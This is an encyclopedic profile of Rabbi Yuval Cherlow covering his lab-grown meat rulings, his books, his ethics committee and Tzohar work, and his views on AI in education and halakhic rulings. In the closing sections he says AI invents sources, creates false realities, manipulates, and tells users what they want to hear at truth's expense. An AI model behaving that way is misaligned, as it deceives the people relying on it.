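In March 2018 Cherlow told the Israeli news site Ynet that "cloned meat produced from a pig" was not forbidden, even with milk. Halakha prohibits eating pork, and eating any meat with dairy, so the remark made headlines abroad. The remark was misleading because a cloned pig is a living animal. JTA's *Rabbi says meat from genetically cloned pig could be eaten by Jews* noted that he seemed to mean meat grown in a laboratory from a pig's cells. A few days later he told a business newspaper that kosher laws did not apply to laboratory-grown meat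 because it had never been alive (Wenkert 2018, *Israeli Rabbi Says Lab-Grown Pork Meat Is Kosher*). Some biographies still say he permitted cloned pigs.

Others had taken a lenient view of laboratory-grown meat before him. In 2013 Menachem Genack, who heads kosher certification at the Orthodox Union in New York, and the Israeli rabbi Shlomo Aviner both said that Jews could eat it with dairy, though Genack did not mention pork.

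Cherlow is more careful in his 2020 article, which is based on a lecture from the week of the interview. He separates cloning from growing meat from a line of cells and deals only with the second. In 2018 he said that the pig's cell loses its identity during production. In 2020 he wrote that the original cell keeps its character completely, and he relied instead on the argument that the finished product was never alive and never meat.

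Many rabbis ask whether the new cells "nullify" the original one, as a large quantity of permitted food can sometimes cancel out a trace of forbidden food. Cherlow thought a closer comparison was the Talmud's discussion of an onion that grew in the sabbatical year, when the Torah restricts farming, and that someone replanted the year after. The rabbis of the Talmud ask whether the new growth changes the status of the old onion.

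He concluded that producers should start with kosher meat if nothing prevents it, partly because other rabbis disagree with him. If there is no other way, he allowed them to use non-kosher meat and people to eat the result. He wanted producers to introduce the food gradually because of possible health risks. He was less clear about dairy. He wrote that it would be wise to treat the product as meat out of regard for the stricter rabbis, but soon afterward warned against classifying it as meat merely to be strict.

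Yoel Kenigsberg and Ari Zivotofsky objected, in a later issue of the same journal, that he had given almost no legal reasons for his conclusion. They noted that producers often start with muscle cells, which were once part of a living animal. They also thought he gave too much weight to hunger, pollution and animal suffering. Rabbis do look for lenient solutions when a woman cannot remarry because her husband is missing, but Kenigsberg and Zivotofsky regard this as an exception. They pointed to a 2019 paper in which Cherlow had added another condition, that the meat is forbidden if it grows in blood.

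In his reply, Cherlow conceded that the subject needed a long and orderly article, which he still intended to write. He agreed that good consequences cannot replace a legal analysis, but argued that they count when several rulings are legitimate and the usual tools cannot settle which to choose. He also argued that preserving life and the natural world are themselves duties under halakha. This position is narrower than his 2018 remarks suggested.

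A later Tzohar position paper, which Cherlow and Stav signed with eight other rabbis, is narrower still. It approves meat grown from the cells of a fertilized chicken egg in the first three days of incubation, or of a cow embryo before it attaches to the womb, if the cells grow on plant-based material. The product then counts as neither meat nor dairy, although one of the ten rabbis opposed cooking it in milk because it looks like meat. The paper leaves open the status of meat grown from other animal cells and does not approve pork.

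### *In His Image* and the earlier books

Cherlow's best-known book in English, *In His Image*, is about the biblical idea that God created human beings in his likeness. Biographies date it to 2014, 2015 or 2016. Maggid Press published the English edition in 2016, according to the scholar Alan Brill's blog, Kavvanah. The earlier dates may come from confusion with the Hebrew book it is based on, which Cherlow reworked heavily for English readers.

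In his interview with Brill, Cherlow said that the likeness cannot be physical, because Jews believe God has no body, and that it lies mainly in free choice and the ability to tell right from wrong. Human beings therefore have the task of protecting and developing the world according to moral and religious standards. He also bases human rights on this idea and regards the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights as part of the same effort, although he thinks Jews would have worded it differently.

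Cherlow objects to religious education that teaches people only to feel small. He grants that humility has good sources. Abraham calls himself dust and ashes, King David calls himself a worm, and a famous letter by the 13th-century rabbi Nahmanides tells its reader always to be humble. But Abraham also argued with God about justice and went to war against four kings, and David ruled a kingdom.

Nahmanides, who is also his main authority on law and morality, taught that a person can keep all the commandments and still be "a scoundrel with the Torah's permission." Cherlow thinks this is possible under any legal system, because no set of rules can fully define moral behavior. The ancient rabbis described people in Noah's time who stole amounts too small for a court to punish. His modern example is a group of Israeli officials whose job was to sell defaulted borrowers' homes, and who bought the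 homes themselves at very low prices. No law forbade this, but he called it corrupt. He says he often meets strictly observant people who assume that whatever halakha does not forbid must be moral.

This standard creates a difficulty for his ruling on single women. He kept the child's welfare out of that discussion partly because halakha rarely treats it as a limit on parents. But the argument of *In His Image* implies that a woman who learns that halakha permits something must still ask whether it is right. His warning about permits for parenthood is moral as well as legal, but it concerns what rabbis or the state may demand of her and leaves her own decision open.

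Brill thought the book belonged in every Jewish day school and synagogue. He described it as a direct moral message for ordinary readers, with dozens of practical cases, and said it was less philosophical or literary than the work of Jonathan Sacks, the former British chief rabbi. But he called the translation "very poor." It rendered the Hebrew for "the ideology of the Torah of the Land of Israel" as "The Torah of Israel's ideology," and his study group found many other mangled passages.

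Brill recommends Cherlow's first two books for the depth and development of his thought. In *VeErastikh Li LeOlam* ("I Will Betroth You to Me Forever", 1994, reprinted 2003), Cherlow asks what God wants from people in an age of national rebirth. Moshe Hayyim Luzzatto, an 18th-century Italian rabbi, asked much the same question, but Cherlow argues that Luzzatto's answer no longer fits because Jews today do not live only for the world to come.

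The second book, from 1997, is about Rabbi Kook and the kind of Torah study that suits a people living in its own land again. Cherlow sets out four ideals in it:

- Study should be "prophetic," which for him means listening to an inner call. He does not expect students to become actual prophets.
- It should involve imagination, feeling, desire and will as well as logic. Students should also accept that their understanding of the Torah is always an estimate.
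- It should look for inner meaning, including the reasons for the commandments and their ethical demands, so students need the Bible, Jewish thought and Kabbalah (Jewish mysticism) alongside the law.
- It should expand to meet a time of national renewal. After the destruction of the Temple, the Talmud says, God had only "the four cubits of halakha" in the world, and Cherlow thinks this confinement should end.

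The third ideal already contains much of the argument against the scoundrel who keeps every rule. The second asks believers to live with limited knowledge, as does his 2022 advice about the authorship of the Torah. The style of the books changed more than these ideas did. Between the works on Kook and *In His Image*, he also published a commentary on the Song of Songs (2003) and a book about prophecy (2007), the subject of his first ideal.

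## What has he done as an ethicist on public committees and at Tzohar?

Cherlow describes himself as wearing two hats, a rabbi's and an ethicist's. As an ethicist, he has served on several public bodies. The best evidence for most of this service is a list he gave Kavvanah in 2016, which has no dates.

### The committees

Cherlow said he served on the Supreme Helsinki Committee for genetic experiments and on "other bio-ethical committees," which he did not name. Helsinki committees review medical experiments on human beings and are named after the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of research ethics for doctors. Israeli hospitals have their own committees, but some research, including genetic experiments, also needs national approval.

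Some short biographies also list him as a member of the committee that recommends each year which new medicines and treatments the state should pay for within a fixed budget. Its members may have to weigh a drug that prolongs a few people's lives against one that makes many people's lives easier. This could be one of the unnamed committees on Cherlow's list, but his membership is unconfirmed.

Cherlow has served on the Press Council, a voluntary body in which journalists, publishers and members of the public maintain a code of ethics and hear complaints against the press. He had probably joined by about 2008, since a Torah in Motion profile that lists him as a member calls his 2007 book on prophecy recent. In 2016 he said he belonged to the council's presidium, or leadership. The profile calls the body the "Presidential Press Council," which is probably a mistranslation of "presidium."

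He has also criticized the press in his own name. Yehuda Meshi-Zahav, the founder of the emergency service ZAKA, was fighting for his life when a broadcaster planned to air an investigation of him. Cherlow called this "unethical and insensitive," according to Israel National News. Several people had accused Meshi-Zahav of sexual abuse, so a delay would have had a downside for them as well.

Cherlow helped found the Takana Forum, which deals with abuse by religious figures in the Religious Zionist community. He told Kavvanah that some religious officials had exploited adults in ways the criminal law did not cover, because the law treated them as two adults with no relationship of authority between them. He told United with Israel that these were among the hardest cases, because a respected man had misused his position and hurt people without breaking any law. Such cases also fit Nahmanides'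 warning about the scoundrel who keeps every rule. By 2016 Israel had changed the law, but Cherlow did not expect this to solve every problem.

A private forum cannot investigate or punish people as the state can, and it may keep crimes from reaching the police. Cherlow's explanation addresses this concern only where the conduct was legal. In criminal cases, he has publicly supported full punishment. He opposed the early release of Ezra Sheinberg, a rabbi in prison for sexual assault. After a court sentenced Malka Leifer, a former school principal, to 15 years for sexual abuse, he said her supporters must ask her victims for forgiveness.

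In 2016 Cherlow was also a director of the Society for the Protection of Nature in Israel, which he called the country's largest environmental organization. He wants rabbis to consider the environment in their rulings. For example, halakha forbids eating insects, and pesticides keep them off leafy greens, but he points out that the chemicals harm people's health and nature.

None of these accounts links Cherlow to a particular committee decision. His own statements are a better guide to how he reasons.

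### Whom should doctors treat first?

In December 2015 the Israeli Medical Association told medical teams at the scene of a terrorist attack to treat the most severely wounded person first, even if that person was the attacker. Physicians for Human Rights had pressed for the directive. Many doctors and politicians opposed it, and Cherlow called it a "grave mistake."

Cherlow told United with Israel, "I disagree with any principle that claims that this is the only principle." He compared following the rule to being an artist who cares only about art and never asks whether it is moral. He thought medical need mattered, but so did "who's the victim and who's the murderer." The argument resembles his theology. He told Kavvanah that God's world contains many contrasting truths, and that trying to fit faith into one idea is "a type of modern idolatry."

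The association's president, Leonid Eidelman, held that a doctor should give treatment "based only on medical decision." This rule spares medics from having to judge guilt in the first minutes after an attack, when they may not know who did what. In his answer, Cherlow did not address this problem or say how much guilt should count against medical need. Treating the victim first when victim and attacker are equally hurt would be a small exception to the rule, but letting an attacker die while setting a victim's broken arm would mean abandoning it.

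During the Covid pandemic, Cherlow saw "room to prioritize a vaccinated patient over one who refused" if treatment was not urgent, according to Israel National News. He accepted peer pressure to get vaccinated as long as it did not become coercion. He criticized a campaign to pay celebrities to be vaccinated, arguing that medical staff and people at high risk had to get the vaccine before anyone tried to persuade the wider public.

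His most unusual Covid ruling was about the priestly blessing, in which kohanim bless the congregation. Halakha bars a kohen who has killed someone from giving it, and Cherlow applied this law to unvaccinated kohanim. The comparison is weak, because the traditional rule is about a man who has caused a death, while an unvaccinated man only raises the risk of one and may never know whether he infected anybody. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Cherlow's distinction between peer pressure and coercion, because it publicly excludes a man from a duty that the Torah gives him, even though it does not force him to be vaccinated.

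Cherlow has also commented on end-of-life issues. He thought it was wrong to take Alta Fixsler, a two-year-old, off life support. When Switzerland reportedly approved a suicide capsule called the Sarco, he predicted that the phenomenon would spread. He also began to promote organ donation after his sister donated a kidney at 65. He told United with Israel that organs became available in about 60% of brain-death cases, and that 80% would end the waiting lists.

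### The Tzohar Ethics Center

Cherlow now does much of this work through the Tzohar Ethics Center. Biographies usually say the center was founded in 2015, but its own description gives no founding year. The center lists Cherlow as its head and Rabbi Uriel Ganzel as its director, two posts that news reports sometimes confuse. Stav is also on the staff list.

The center says it wants Israel to treat ethics as one of its foundations. It divides its work between forming Jewish positions on difficult questions and helping to put those positions into practice.

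Anyone can send it a question, and many of the questions are about everyday life. One person who had paid for a baking workshop asked whether they were allowed to give the recipe to a friend. Another asked whether it is theft to push a product that the customer doesn't need. A widow asked whether halakha obliged her to share an inheritance with her late husband's daughter when civil law did not. The medical questions include whether a family longing for another daughter may use genetic testing of embryos for emotional reasons.

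The longer publications include a guide to the moral problems of dating and a paper on carrying a personal weapon for self-defense. The center also teaches courses, counsels patients and their families, and produces a podcast in which Cherlow discusses current affairs. The podcast's Hebrew title contains the same pun on responsa as his book *Reshut HaTzibbur*.

Cherlow also spoke at a left-wing rally in Tel Aviv against corruption, which he called "a strategic threat." He answered critics by warning that the right would fall if it did not fight corruption. When Naftali Bennett was education minister, Cherlow called for rejecting the ministry's "dangerous" code of ethics. More recently, he proposed five reforms to Israel's mental health system. The Hebrew University gave him its Rothberg Prize for Jewish Education while he headed the center.

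### Artificial intelligence in religious schools

The center's website has a section on AI, but Cherlow's fullest treatment of the subject is a Hebrew essay for Israel's state religious schools, dated Hanukkah, December 2024. It seems to belong to a collection that Othniel Mantzur and Adi Dimri introduced in January 2025. They present new inventions as part of the world's spiritual progress toward redemption. Cherlow is more cautious. He starts with a verse from Hosea that says the righteous walk in God's ways and sinners stumble in them. He reasons that if even God's ways can lead to a fall, every tool can do good or harm.

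Cherlow uses AI himself, mainly for religious and ethical subjects. It gathers material and does technical work, so he can start at a more advanced point. But he warns that AI can mislead people by creating a false reality, and that it invents sources, a weakness he thinks it learned from humans. He adds that people do not control AI and in many fields cannot even follow how it works. He also worries about manipulation, the loss of privacy and shallower thinking.

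He doesn't think schools can keep AI out, because so many systems already contain it. He also argues that Judaism fights forbidden content, such as idolatry, but uses tools. He admits that the line between content and tools is not sharp for AI. This weakens the argument considerably, since a system that answers moral and religious questions is supplying content.

Cherlow wants schools to teach the subject through an organized program and outlines eight points for it. Pupils should learn what AI is, where they encounter it and how to use it wisely. Schools should write a code of ethics for its use in assignments, as universities already have. Outside supervision of AI is weak, so pupils also need an inner drive to do what is right. They should ask what they ought to do with AI as well as what they can do.

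To teach transparency, he cites the Mishnah's rule that whoever withdrew money from the Temple treasury could not wear clothes that might hide coins. His final and, in his view, most important point is that pupils should develop skills a level above what AI can do. This is also the hardest to plan for, because AI keeps improving.

After writing all this, Cherlow asked an AI program for a curriculum that would train pupils to use it. The answer was mostly technical, and the small part about values dealt mainly with avoiding misuse. He contrasted this with the full moral and religious education he had in mind. But he had asked for training in how to use the program, so a technical answer was unsurprising.

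### Can AI give a religious ruling?

Cherlow had already discussed AI and halakha in a lecture at Bar-Ilan University. The rabbi and philosopher Michael Abraham, an opponent, gives a detailed account of it in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, from around September 2023. (He is not the journalist who wrote about Cherlow's yeshiva.) According to Abraham, Cherlow set aside the mistakes of existing software and asked about a system good enough to give halakhic rulings, but he still had three reservations.

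One was about who may give rulings. Halakha limits who can do so or serve as a judge, and AI does not seem to belong to any group that qualifies. Michael Abraham replies that such limits matter only for bodies with formal authority, such as the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court. In his view, today's rabbis give rulings because they are experts, so people could also rely on a machine with enough expertise. He grants that a local rabbi has formal authority, but only because the community consents, and it could just as well appoint a cattle herder.

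He suggests testing AI on the rabbinic ordination examinations and suspects it would do fairly well, because they don't require original thought. Cherlow criticized the same examinations in 1998, so he would hardly accept a good result as proof.

Cherlow also argued that a rabbi should fit the ruling to the person and the circumstances. His example was Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the 20th century, who allowed a guide dog into a synagogue. Cherlow thought Feinstein first saw that human need required him to allow it and only then looked for legal arguments. Michael Abraham responds that AI may also learn to fit rulings this way. But he thinks a rabbi should instead present the halakhic options and the drawbacks of each, and leave the choice to the person who asked.

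Cherlow's remaining reservation was that people usually bring a question partly to form a relationship with the rabbi, who should go on talking with them after answering it. Michael Abraham calls this "a very weak argument," because it gives some people a reason to prefer a rabbi but doesn't justify forbidding anyone to use AI.

He is right that a preference for human contact cannot justify a general ban. But his case assumes that a ruling is an attempt to reach the correct answer through sound arguments. Cherlow thinks a ruling is also something one person does for another, and better software would not settle that disagreement.

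Cherlow's practical conclusion was that a rabbi may use AI to help him think but must make the decision himself. Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, whom Michael Abraham also quotes, was more hostile to AI. He insisted that only human thought can decide halakha, and cited an opinion that a person who makes a mistake in checking a Torah scroll is preferable to a computer that makes none. Rabbi Aharon Harel's position is closer to Cherlow's. According to *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026), he uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as a halakhic authority.

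The center has published an abridged position paper on AI rulings and a separate article, *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*. The center gives no date or author for the article, but Cherlow may well have written it, because it is in the first person and covers much of the same ground as the lecture.

The author believes that all rabbis today accept that only a qualified rabbi can rule, but this overlooks Michael Abraham, who disagrees. The article does concede several points to Abraham's side. Some halakhic works already do little more than collect earlier rulings, much as AI does. AI might learn from millions of responsa how emotion and experience affect a ruling, and some human authorities barely consider either. The author also cites Rabbi Kook's view that the public's acceptance of a ruling matters. This could help either side, because religious people might accept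 AI's answers whatever rabbis think.

The article's argument therefore relies mostly on human contact. In Exodus, Moses tells his father-in-law Jethro that people come to him "to seek God," which the author takes to mean more than a practical solution. In the author's view, even a written answer can connect two people if the reader knows a person wrote it. The author sometimes hopes and sometimes expects that religious people will not turn to AI in the end.

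This contact can be slight, as Cherlow's online answers show. On August 26, 2026, he replied on Kipa to a confused question about using AI speech on a YouTube channel. He wrote that he did not understand the question, saw no problem if the channel disclosed its use of AI, and suggested sending a corrected version.

The center has also considered whether people may give AI moral responsibility for decisions about human life. Cherlow's idea of the image of God, which rests on free choice, suggests a reason for doubt. Michael Abraham is much less worried about such decisions. He argues that self-driving cars would kill far fewer people than human drivers do, and that lawmakers or an ethics committee could set the rules for cases where people disagree about the right choice.

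In September 2026, before the Jewish High Holidays, Cherlow wrote an essay that used AI as an aid to self-examination. He modeled it on a Hasidic story about a rabbi who learned from a baby and a thief. He wrote that AI pretends to be a real intelligence and free of outside influence, and that it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. He said people should look for the same faults in themselves. He also found things to imitate, such as AI's diligence and the way it tries another approach when a user scolds it. He told readers to repent for passing off its work as their own and for wasting time playing with it. He suggested that they ask AI what it has learned about them and what they need to correct, but not accept the answer as it stands.
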